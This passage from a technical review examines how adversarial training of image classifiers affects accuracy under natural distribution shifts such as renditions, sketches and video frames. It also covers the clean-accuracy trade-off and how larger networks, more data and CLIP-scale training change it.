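The gain on ImageNet-R can't be credited to adversarial training alone, because these networks also differ from ordinary ones in their denoising blocks and much of their training recipe. Denoising probably doesn't fully explain the gain either. Taori and colleagues describe all three networks in the cluster as feature-denoising models, but their model list includes only two such models. The third network on the list from Xie and colleagues is a plain ResNet-152, trained for comparison. If these three networks make up the cluster, adversarial training without denoising also produced a positive ρ and τ.

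Resistance to attack does not explain the results either. The ResNeXt-101 with denoising averages about 41% accuracy under the four mild attacks of Taori and colleagues, while the ResNet-50 trained at l∞ with ε = 4/255 averages about 60%. Across all their non-standard models, the correlation between ρ under attack and ρ on ImageNet-R is only 0.30.

### Plain adversarial training on renditions

Other tests of networks without denoising give smaller gains or none. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at l∞ with ε = 4/255 and found 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R, against 36.1% for the standard network, so τ is −4.7 points. The gap between clean and shifted accuracy shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but the adversarially trained network also had lower clean accuracy, which left less room for a drop.

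Even so, this network is probably far above the trend. Its clean accuracy on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R is 74.9%, compared with 92.1% for the standard ResNet-50. A trend with a slope of 1 on the logit scale would predict only about 13% accuracy for it on ImageNet-R. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single standard network, but the ResNet-152 in the same comparison suggests a steeper slope, which would lower the prediction further.

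*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* includes a series of ResNet-50s trained with the same settings except for the attack. This allows a cleaner comparison because the series comes close to the matched pairs that collections of released models lack. The table shows their accuracy in percent for six l2 budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| l2 budget ε | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
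|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 63.7 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.25 | 74.1 | 61.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 60.0 | 38.9 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 57.0 | 39.0 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 48.9 | 37.0 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 33.1 | 17.2 |

Plain adversarial training can therefore raise accuracy on renditions without denoising blocks or a larger network. The gain on ImageNet-R reaches 3.2 points at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. With 30,000 test images, sampling error is about half a point, though there is only one trained network per budget. The network trained at ε = 1 also loses almost 7 points on ImageNetV2, so whether this training helps or hurts depends on the type of shift.

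On ImageNet-Sketch, the gain peaks at 1.8 points at ε = 0.25 and is almost gone by ε = 1. Both budgets count as weak adversarial training. At ε = 3, a strong budget, τ is +1.2 points on ImageNet-R and −2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. For that network, a trend with a slope of 1 would predict about 23% on ImageNet-R and 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the network is probably well above the trend on both sets.

The one transformer result is less favourable. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports that adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-R accuracy of a CrossViT from 45.7% to 35.7%. Its clean accuracy on the same 200 classes fell from 95.6% to 85.5%, so the gap between the two stayed at about 50 points. Combining adversarial training with training for rotation invariance gave an ImageNet-R accuracy of 41.1%, still below that of the original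 network.

Other methods improve accuracy on renditions with less loss of clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix, which applies random sequences of simple edits to the training images, with DeepAugment, which distorts them by passing them through image-processing networks with scrambled internals. Together these raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8% and lowered its clean accuracy on the same classes by 0.1 points. Taori and colleagues measured a ρ of +10.2 for this network, less than half that of the best feature-denoising network, but its τ of +10.7 is nearly twice that network's. For classifying drawings, the higher τ is preferable. AdvProp, a weak form of adversarial training, produced the most accurate model on ImageNet-R among those trained without extra data.

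### Neighbouring video frames

The video test measures whether a classifier stays correct as a scene changes slightly. The score that Shankar and colleagues use can be written as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}\text{-}k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_{b\in\mathcal{N}_k(a_j)}\mathbf{1}[f(b)=y_j]$$

Here n is the number of clips, aⱼ is the anchor frame of clip j and yⱼ is its label. The set 𝒩ₖ(aⱼ) contains the frames at most k steps away that reviewers judged similar to the anchor. The term in bold is 1 if the prediction f(b) is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake makes the minimum 0 and the whole clip counts as wrong. With k = 10, the score covers about 0.3 seconds on either side of the anchor, and a typical clip has 20 neighbouring frames.

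This score is much stricter than the one in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), which covers only cases where the classifier got the first frame right and then checks one other frame at a fixed distance from it. The best classifiers lost only about 3% under that score, while the median losses in the test by Shankar and colleagues were 16 and 10 points on the two video sets.

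Clean accuracy in this test means accuracy on the anchor frames alone. The table compares the feature-denoising ResNeXt-101 with two standard networks, including VGG-11, which has similar accuracy on those frames. Figures are percentages.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor → worst frame | YTBB-Robust: anchor → worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 67.5 → 52.5 | 57.0 → 43.8 |
| Standard VGG-11 | 57.3 → 41.3 | 54.7 → 38.4 |
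| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 with denoising | 54.3 → 40.8 | 53.6 → 43.2 |

On YTBB-Robust, the adversarially trained network beats VGG-11 by almost five points on the worst frames, despite slightly lower anchor accuracy, but it doesn't beat the standard ResNet-50. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it is nearly 12 points behind the ResNet-50, although its accuracy drops less between the anchor and the worst frame. Shankar and colleagues report that it has a modest 3-point advantage over models of similar anchor accuracy.

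Taori and colleagues found the same pattern across more networks. Their lp-robust models have an average ρ of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust, though these averages may not describe adversarial training alone because the group includes three networks trained only on random noise. The adversarially robust ResNet-50s have an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, and their average ρ is lower than the whole group's, at +4.3 and +3.9. A few of these ResNet-50s beat their standard counterparts on YTBB-Robust.

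Lp-norm robustness is much more closely linked to robustness on neighbouring video frames than to robustness on new photographs. Among the non-standard models, ρ under attack has a correlation of 0.84 with ρ on the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust. When Taori and colleagues treated the anchor frames as new photographs, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.35. Both tests use the same videos, so the closer link must come from comparing neighbouring frames.

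A neighbouring video frame shows the same object against the same background in nearly the same light. Reviewers discarded frames with significant motion, background change or blur, so the remaining frames differ only slightly from the anchor frame, much like the images in an lp ball around it. A new photograph of a different object of the same class is not a slightly changed version of an existing image, so robustness to small changes is less relevant.

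Changes between video frames still only loosely resemble lp perturbations. If a dark edge moves by one pixel against a bright wall, some pixel values can change by more than 100/255, far beyond a budget of 4/255. A network can therefore be perfectly robust within its lp ball and still misclassify the next frame.

The correlation of 0.84 also doesn't prove that lp-norm robustness causes stability on video. Robustness to JPEG compression correlates with ρ at 0.80 on the same frames. Yet Shankar and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images lost 15.6 points between the anchor and the worst frame, slightly more than the standard network's 15.0. The case for adversarial training is stronger because the adversarially trained networks are above the trend. Taori and colleagues also found that lp-robust models with higher accuracy under attack tend to have higher ρ on neighbouring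 frames.

Training on video improves accuracy on video far more than adversarial training does. Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on frames from each source dataset, and its worst-frame accuracy rose from 52.5% to 65.7% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 43.8% to 82.0% on YTBB-Robust. Most of this gain came from better accuracy on the anchor frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the drop in accuracy from anchor to worst frame hardly changed.

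### Single frames from YTBB-Robust

The anchor frames of YTBB-Robust are a less convincing exception. Two ResNet-50s, one trained against l2 perturbations and one against l∞, both have a ρ of +6.4 points there. A third, trained with random noise and a one-step attack, has a ρ of +5.0 points. The lp-robust networks still have no positive τ in most cases.

The +6.4 on YouTube frames is weak evidence for a benefit specific to adversarial training. It seems to contradict the near-zero ρ on ImageNetV2, since the frames are effectively new photographs too, but the baseline trend fits this dataset poorly, and methods unrelated to worst-case perturbations also produce high values. A ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on greyscale images has a ρ of +6.9 and a τ of +1.8, and their JPEG-trained network has a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3. Perhaps training on degraded pictures of many kinds helps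 with YouTube frames. None of these methods had consistently positive results across the other collections of photographs.

### What the exceptions have in common

Paintings and neighbouring video frames both usually keep an object's outline recognisable while changing its fine detail, although a painting differs from a photograph in nearly every pixel and a neighbouring frame may look identical to the anchor frame. ObjectNet instead changes viewpoint, rotation and background, and adversarial training has no visible advantage there. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar pattern with data augmentation methods, which helped when texture and local image statistics changed but not when pictures of shop fronts came from a different country.

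Weaker dependence on texture would explain the gains on renditions, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gains are smaller on ImageNet-Sketch, which has hardly any natural texture, than on ImageNet-R. The choice of classes may be part of the reason. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 classes for ImageNet-R partly to avoid having to distinguish similar classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, while ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000. A network that has lost some ability to tell similar classes apart would lose more accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

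Adversarial training therefore helps under some natural shifts. It does not improve accuracy on the photograph collections that resemble ImageNet, but a ResNet-50 trained with a moderate l2 budget recognises more renditions than a standard ResNet-50. On neighbouring video frames, adversarial training makes predictions more stable than clean accuracy would suggest, but it rarely makes more of them correct.

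## The loss of clean accuracy and whether larger training runs reduce it

Adversarially trained networks score below standard ones on most natural shifts mainly because their clean accuracy is lower. If a bigger network, more data or a better training recipe closed that gap, much of the negative τ would disappear.

### Clean accuracy at each budget

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks at nine l2 budgets, plus a standard version of each. They were studying transfer to new tasks, but their results also measure the loss of clean accuracy. They trained every network from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), with the same learning-rate schedule and a three-step attack. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, with budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The last two columns are ResNet-50s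 with layers two and four times as wide.

| l2 budget ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, 2× wide | ResNet-50, 4× wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| 0.01 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| 0.03 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| 0.1 | 68.8 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
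| 1 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 60.9 | 65.2 |

The ResNet-50 loses almost no clean accuracy up to ε = 0.05. From ε = 0.5 upwards, it loses roughly four to five points per unit of ε, reaching a total loss of 13.0 points at ε = 3 and 19.7 at ε = 5. The double-width network gains 0.3 points at the smallest values of ε, but a gain this small could be chance because each result comes from one trained network.

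Wider networks lose less clean accuracy. At ε = 3, the ResNet-18 loses 16.7 points and the widest ResNet-50 loses 8.2, although both were trained on the same images. Salman and colleagues also trained six other architectures at ε = 3, and these lost between 11 and 21 points. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain the differences, because VGG-16 loses 16.9 points and DenseNet-161 loses 11.3, even though VGG-16 has about five times as many parameters.

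Under l∞ budgets, the ResNet-50's clean accuracy falls to 73.7% at ε = 0.5/255, 69.1% at 2/255, 63.9% at 4/255 and 54.5% at 8/255. The ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues tested at 8/255 had only 47.9%. Clean accuracy can therefore differ by nearly seven points between laboratories that use the same architecture and budget, so some of the loss in accuracy in any published figure comes from the training recipe.

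### How the loss carries over to shifted data

The definitions of ρ and τ imply a simple identity. For a standard network f with clean accuracy a and its adversarially trained version f′ with clean accuracy a′,

$$\tau(f')=\big[\beta(a')-\beta(a)\big]+\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in shifted accuracy that the baseline trend predicts from the change in clean accuracy, and it is negative whenever adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The second is the change in effective robustness. A network with a ρ of zero can still lose many points on shifted data through the first bracket alone.

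ImageNetV2 shows this clearly, because *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports scores on it for the same ResNet-50s. The prediction in the table comes from the straight line Recht and colleagues fitted to standard models.

| l2 budget ε | Clean | Line predicts | ImageNetV2 score | Difference from line | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 63.9 | 63.7 | −0.2 | – |
| 0.25 | 74.1 | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
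| 0.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | −3.7 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 58.0 | 57.0 | −1.0 | −6.7 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 48.9 | −0.6 | −14.8 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 42.1 | 42.5 | +0.4 | −21.2 |

At ε = 3, the drop in clean accuracy accounts for 14.4 of the 14.8 points lost on ImageNetV2. The distance from the line relating clean accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy never exceeds a point, which is about the sampling error of the test set. Because the line's slope is a little above 1, each point of clean accuracy lost lowers ImageNetV2 accuracy by slightly more than a point.

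On ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, the network trained at ε = 3 loses about 13 points because its clean accuracy is lower and gains about 14 by rising above the trend, assuming the trend has a slope of 1 on the logit scale. This leaves the reported net gain of 1.2 points (τ). A form of adversarial training that reduced clean accuracy less could therefore turn this small gain into a large one, provided that the rise above the trend stayed the same.

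### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

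If there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one gives the right label only 51% of the time, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A standard classifier will rely on that average. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than the standard classifier's.

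A larger network or a longer training run cannot avoid this loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, at this perturbation budget, a classifier with clean error δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ when the strong feature is 95% reliable. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Which classifier is more accurate under a natural shift depends on which features the shift damages. If a new camera halves η, the average of the weak features is right only 93.3% of the time, and the robust classifier becomes more accurate. If the shift instead lowers the strong feature's reliability to 85% and leaves the weak ones unchanged, the robust classifier falls about 15 points behind. The results so far would fit this explanation if the weak patterns persist in new photographs collected like the old ones and mostly disappear in paintings.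 Spurious-feature theory builds on the same idea.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

$$\Pr[\text{error under attack}]=\underbrace{\Pr[f(x)\neq y]}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{\Pr[f(x)=y,\ \exists\,\delta\in\mathcal S:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

Boundary error counts images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe. If a classifier always gives the same answer, no perturbation can change its output, but it is wrong half the time.

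Unlike the stripes, a photograph of a dog is still recognisable to people after every pixel value has moved by 4/255, which is an ordinary perturbation budget. A classifier can therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on photographs. Robustness could still reduce accuracy by a smaller amount, because a network that also uses patterns invisible to people might be more accurate than one that ignores them.

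The division leads to a training method, TRADES, which minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss on the clean image and a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at a low weight has higher clean accuracy than one trained with ordinary adversarial training (87.9% against 84.3%) but lower accuracy under attack (40.3% against 44.4%).

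Only natural error matters on shifted images that nobody has attacked. A method that mainly reduces boundary error can therefore improve greatly on attack benchmarks without improving under natural shift.

### Too little data as the cause

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, show that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. They attribute the loss to the limited number of training examples. Their later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), analyses the problem in linear regression, where a two-feature example is enough to show the mechanism.

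Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁ and that test inputs have variance 1 along x₁ and 10 along x₂. With no training examples in these two directions, the fit with the smallest weights is (0, 0), and its expected squared error is 1. One correctly labelled example, x = (1, 1) with y = 1, can represent a perturbed training image. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and the smallest is (0.5, 0.5). Adding it nearly triples the error, to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, because the fit now gives weight to x₂, the direction in which test inputs vary most. Adding a second example, x = (1, −1) with y = 1, leaves (1, 0) as the only solution and reduces the error to zero.

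Unlabelled data can provide much of the same benefit. Raghunathan and colleagues use robust self-training, in which a standard model labels extra images and a second model then trains adversarially on all of them. In the regression example, unlabelled inputs show how much x₂ varies. If the second model matches the example (1, 1) while staying as close as possible to the standard model's predictions on those inputs, its weights are about (0.91, 0.09) and its error is 0.09, well below the standard model's. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training achieved higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than ordinary adversarial training.

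If limited data is the main cause of the loss in clean accuracy, larger datasets should move adversarially trained models back up the baseline trend, and τ on sets like ImageNetV2 should approach zero. This alone gives no reason to expect a change in ρ. Extra data often raises ρ for standard models too, so a fair test needs a standard model trained on the same data.

Network capacity also seems to matter. In Salman and colleagues' grid, every network was trained on the same images, but the wider ones lost much less accuracy. Neither a fixed property of the data nor a shortage of data would explain this difference by itself. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposed that robust classifiers may exist but need to be more complex than standard ones. This explanation is compatible with a shortage of data, since a larger network usually needs more data too.

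### Newer architectures and training recipes

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes without extra data. At l∞ with ε = 4/255, larger networks in a family generally lose less clean accuracy, but the loss shrinks slowly with size. ConvNeXt-L loses 6.2 points, only 0.9 fewer than ConvNeXt-S, although it has almost four times as many parameters.

Better training recipes recover part of the lost clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues started from a Swin-S with 73.9% clean accuracy and 48.7% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. They raised these figures to 76.6% and 55.6% by adding random image edits, blending pairs of training images, softening the labels and averaging the weights over time. Blending pairs contributed most of the gain.

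*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports similar results for a ConvNeXt-L with a small stack of convolutions in place of its first layer. The model started from weights trained in the standard way and reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Singh et al. found that a second attack step during training contributed little to the improvement. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) compares networks based on XCiT, another transformer, trained with and without attacks, and reports that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10%.

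ViT-B loses only 2.4 points, but its standard version is unusually weak. Liu and colleagues also tested a ViT-B that first learned to fill in hidden patches of images, a method called MAE. Its clean accuracy is 83.6%, 10.2 points higher than that of the adversarially trained ViT-B. As Liu and colleagues suggest, adversarial training probably works partly as data augmentation for a design that otherwise overfits.

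These newer networks gain more on renditions than the ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues did. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for standard training and then for adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 23.0 → 21.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 40.5 → 47.2 | 27.9 → 29.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 → 70.1 | 44.2 → 42.0 | 32.5 → 23.8 |
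| XCiT-L | 83.0 → 75.1 | 46.2 → 49.0 | 34.4 → 34.4 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 23.7 → 35.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.4 → 39.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 40.1 → 45.1 |

τ is positive for thirteen of the benchmark's fourteen pairs on ImageNet-R and for eight on ImageNet-Sketch. The CrossViT that lost ten points on ImageNet-R is therefore an exception among transformers. The one negative pair on ImageNet-R is the wide ResNet-50. Its standard version has 81.5% clean accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the same architecture in Salman and colleagues' grid, so a better training recipe probably explains much of the standard version's advantage.

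Some of the other gains also depend on which standard model is used for comparison. ViT-B's gain of 17.9 points on ImageNet-R shrinks to 0.9 against the MAE version, and its gain of 12 points on ImageNet-Sketch becomes a loss of 0.7. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-L have stronger standard versions, so their gains of five to seven points are better evidence.

Accuracy on renditions also rises well above the trend. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L and the standard ResNet-152 have the same clean accuracy, but on ImageNet-R the ConvNeXt-L scores 59.4% and the ResNet-152 scores 40.5%. The difference in architecture may account for some of this 19-point gap, but the gap is far larger than any difference seen on ImageNetV2.

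Standard networks still gain more from extra data than from adversarial training. A standard ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of about 14 million images, has 86.6% clean accuracy and scores 64.2% on ImageNet-R and 49.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting adversarial training from such a network gives little of this benefit. For Swin-B, it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1 points.

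### Generalist++

Some researchers try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by changing the training procedure instead of the data. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues train two or three copies of one network on separate tasks. One copy learns from clean images, another from l∞ perturbations and, in the three-copy version, a third from l2 perturbations. A running average combines their weights into a global network. Later in training, the copies restart from that average every five epochs so that they don't drift too far apart. The final network is no larger than an ordinary one.

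On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on clean and l∞ tasks reaches 89.1% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.3% and 44.4% for ordinary adversarial training. The method therefore raises both figures instead of raising one by lowering the other.

The gain is much smaller on ImageNet, where clean accuracy rises from 64.0% to 65.5% for a ResNet-50 and from 68.5% to 68.9% for a wide ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50, the method recovers about an eighth of the clean accuracy lost relative to the standard ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues. Wang, Mo and colleagues also doubled the number of epochs for ImageNet, which may explain some of the gain.

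Their tests of distribution shift use only synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, such as brightness changes and simulated glass blur. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, the three-copy version raises the ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8%. This gain is smaller than the gain in clean accuracy, but for a wider network it is larger. The comparison doesn't include a network with standard training, so it can't be used to calculate ρ, or τ relative to standard training. If the network stayed on the trend, a method that recovers 1.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet would recover about 1.6 points on ImageNetV2.

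### Training on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) increased the amount of training data far more. Its method, AdvXL, saves computation by training first on images shrunk to half their width and height, mostly with a one-step attack. A short second stage uses full-sized images and three attack steps. The web images in the training data have captions instead of class labels, so the image network learns to match each perturbed image to its caption, as encoded by a fixed text network.

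The table shows results at l∞ with ε = 4/255. The letters B, L and H stand for base, large and huge networks, and the number is the width of an image patch in pixels. Every run includes ImageNet. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned web images.

| Network | Added data | Images seen in first stage | Clean | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
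| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Two ViT-L rows in the table isolate the effect of data variety, because they use the same network and number of training steps but one also trains on ImageNet-21K. Adding that dataset raises clean accuracy by only 1.0 point and accuracy under attack by 1.4 points. Training longer on the larger dataset adds another 1.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. Most of the improvement in the last rows therefore comes from increasing several things at once, and their separate effects can't be determined from the table.

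The largest AdvXL network, with a billion parameters, reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier model, the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues, had 78.9% and 59.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, natural error fell from 21.1 to 16.1 points and boundary error from 19.3 to 12.9. More recently, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% under AutoAttack for a model trained with the help of generated images. The model's clean accuracy must be at least that high, but the figure doesn't show how much adversarial training reduced it.

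Clean accuracy of 83.9% is about what a standard ConvNeXt-L reaches on ImageNet alone, so scale can make up for the loss relative to an ordinary ImageNet model, but it has not closed the gap with a standard model that has similar resources. In the closest match, ViT-L with ImageNet-21K, the adversarially trained network reaches 77.2% and the standard one tested by Liu and colleagues reaches 85.8%. On ImageNet alone, the adversarially trained ViT-L is 10.3 points below the MAE version. The loss thus appears to shrink from about ten points to about nine with ten times as many images, but this is only a rough estimate because the training recipes differ.

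The billion-parameter network is still 2.7 points behind the standard ConvNeXt-L trained with ImageNet-21K, which has a fifth of the parameters and saw about a hundredth as many images. These results only partly fit the finite-data explanation, because more data helps both adversarial and standard training, and the gap closes slowly.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested AdvXL under several kinds of attack but not under natural shift. If the largest network followed Recht and colleagues' linear fit between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy, it would score 72.9% on ImageNetV2, slightly below the 74.2% of the standard ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone. Its training on web images might raise its score above that prediction, but the gain would come from the data unless the network also outscored a standard one trained on the same data.

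### Adversarially trained CLIP models

Better evidence on natural shift at this scale comes from CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images. They classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, so they need no training on ImageNet. This is called zero-shot classification. OpenAI's original CLIP is much more accurate on many shifted sets than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, and adversarial training could reduce that advantage.

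TeCoA and FARE adapt OpenAI's pretrained image encoder with a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet. TeCoA uses the class labels in text form, while FARE uses no labels and keeps the features of perturbed images close to the original encoder's features for clean ones. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared both with ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B.

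The table shows percent accuracy on unattacked images. L/14 and H/14 are network sizes, as before. "V2 above line" is the ImageNetV2 score minus the score predicted by Recht and colleagues' line. This difference is a rough version of ρ.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | V2 above line | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | 75.5 | 69.8 | +6.2 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
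| OpenCLIP, L/14 | 72.8 | 65.4 | +4.8 | 59.9 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 80.1 | 70.5 | +1.8 | 47.6 | 32.5 | 80.1 | 58.4 |
| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 74.5 | 67.3 | +4.8 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 74.9 | 64.1 | +1.2 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 54.2 |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 70.8 | 62.2 | +3.8 | 43.9 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 56.7 |
| ΔCLIP, H/14 | 74.8 | 66.7 | +3.9 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 |

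TeCoA and FARE start from OpenAI's L/14 model, so τ can be calculated directly. At ε = 4/255, TeCoA's clean accuracy is only 0.6 points below the original's, but it loses 29 points on ObjectNet, 51 on ImageNet-A and 13 on ImageNet-R. FARE loses 25 points on ObjectNet and 47 on ImageNet-A. Almost none of this damage shows up in clean accuracy, whereas in the ResNets, the drop expected from lower clean accuracy accounted for most of the loss on new photographs.

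The contrast is even sharper for TeCoA at ε = 2/255, where training on ImageNet with labels raises clean accuracy by 4.6 points but lowers ObjectNet accuracy by 21 points. The positive values in the "V2 above line" column mean that all four adapted models are above the line for standard ImageNet networks, but they are all closer to it than the model they were adapted from.

Adversarial training may not be responsible for all of this. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the adapted models overfit to ImageNet, which is far less varied than CLIP's original data, and ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet could have a similar effect. Their comparison doesn't include a third model adapted in the same way but without perturbations, which would separate the two causes.

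Doubling the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 4/255, with the method and fine-tuning data fixed, lowers TeCoA's accuracy by another 5.2 points on ImageNet, 8.0 on ObjectNet and 12.7 on ImageNet-A. FARE loses another 3.7, 9.5 and 16.9 points on the same datasets. Both also lose more than five points on ImageNet-R. Stronger perturbations therefore reduce accuracy by themselves, even on renditions, where adversarial training usually helped networks trained on ImageNet alone. The original CLIP already recognises 88% of the renditions, so it may have little to gain from relying less on texture.

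Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they adversarially trained a ViT-B initialized from CLIP's image encoder. Its clean accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 74.7% when training started from scratch. The training curves suggested that the CLIP-initialized network had to relearn its features almost entirely.

ΔCLIP avoids most of this loss. It was trained on more than five billion perturbed images in its first stage, then in two shorter stages with larger images and more attack steps. Under attack at ε = 4/255, its ImageNet accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for the best of the adapted models and zero for OpenAI's CLIP. On unattacked images, it is more accurate than the four adapted models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

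ΔCLIP scores higher than OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, by 2.0 points on ImageNet, 3.4 on ObjectNet, 6.4 on ImageNet-R and 8.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that adversarial training from the start gives robustness with little or no loss of clean performance. The comparison doesn't establish this, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network, takes larger input images, and was trained on over three times as many images, half of the time with improved synthetic captions. Any of these differences could raise accuracy without adversarial training.

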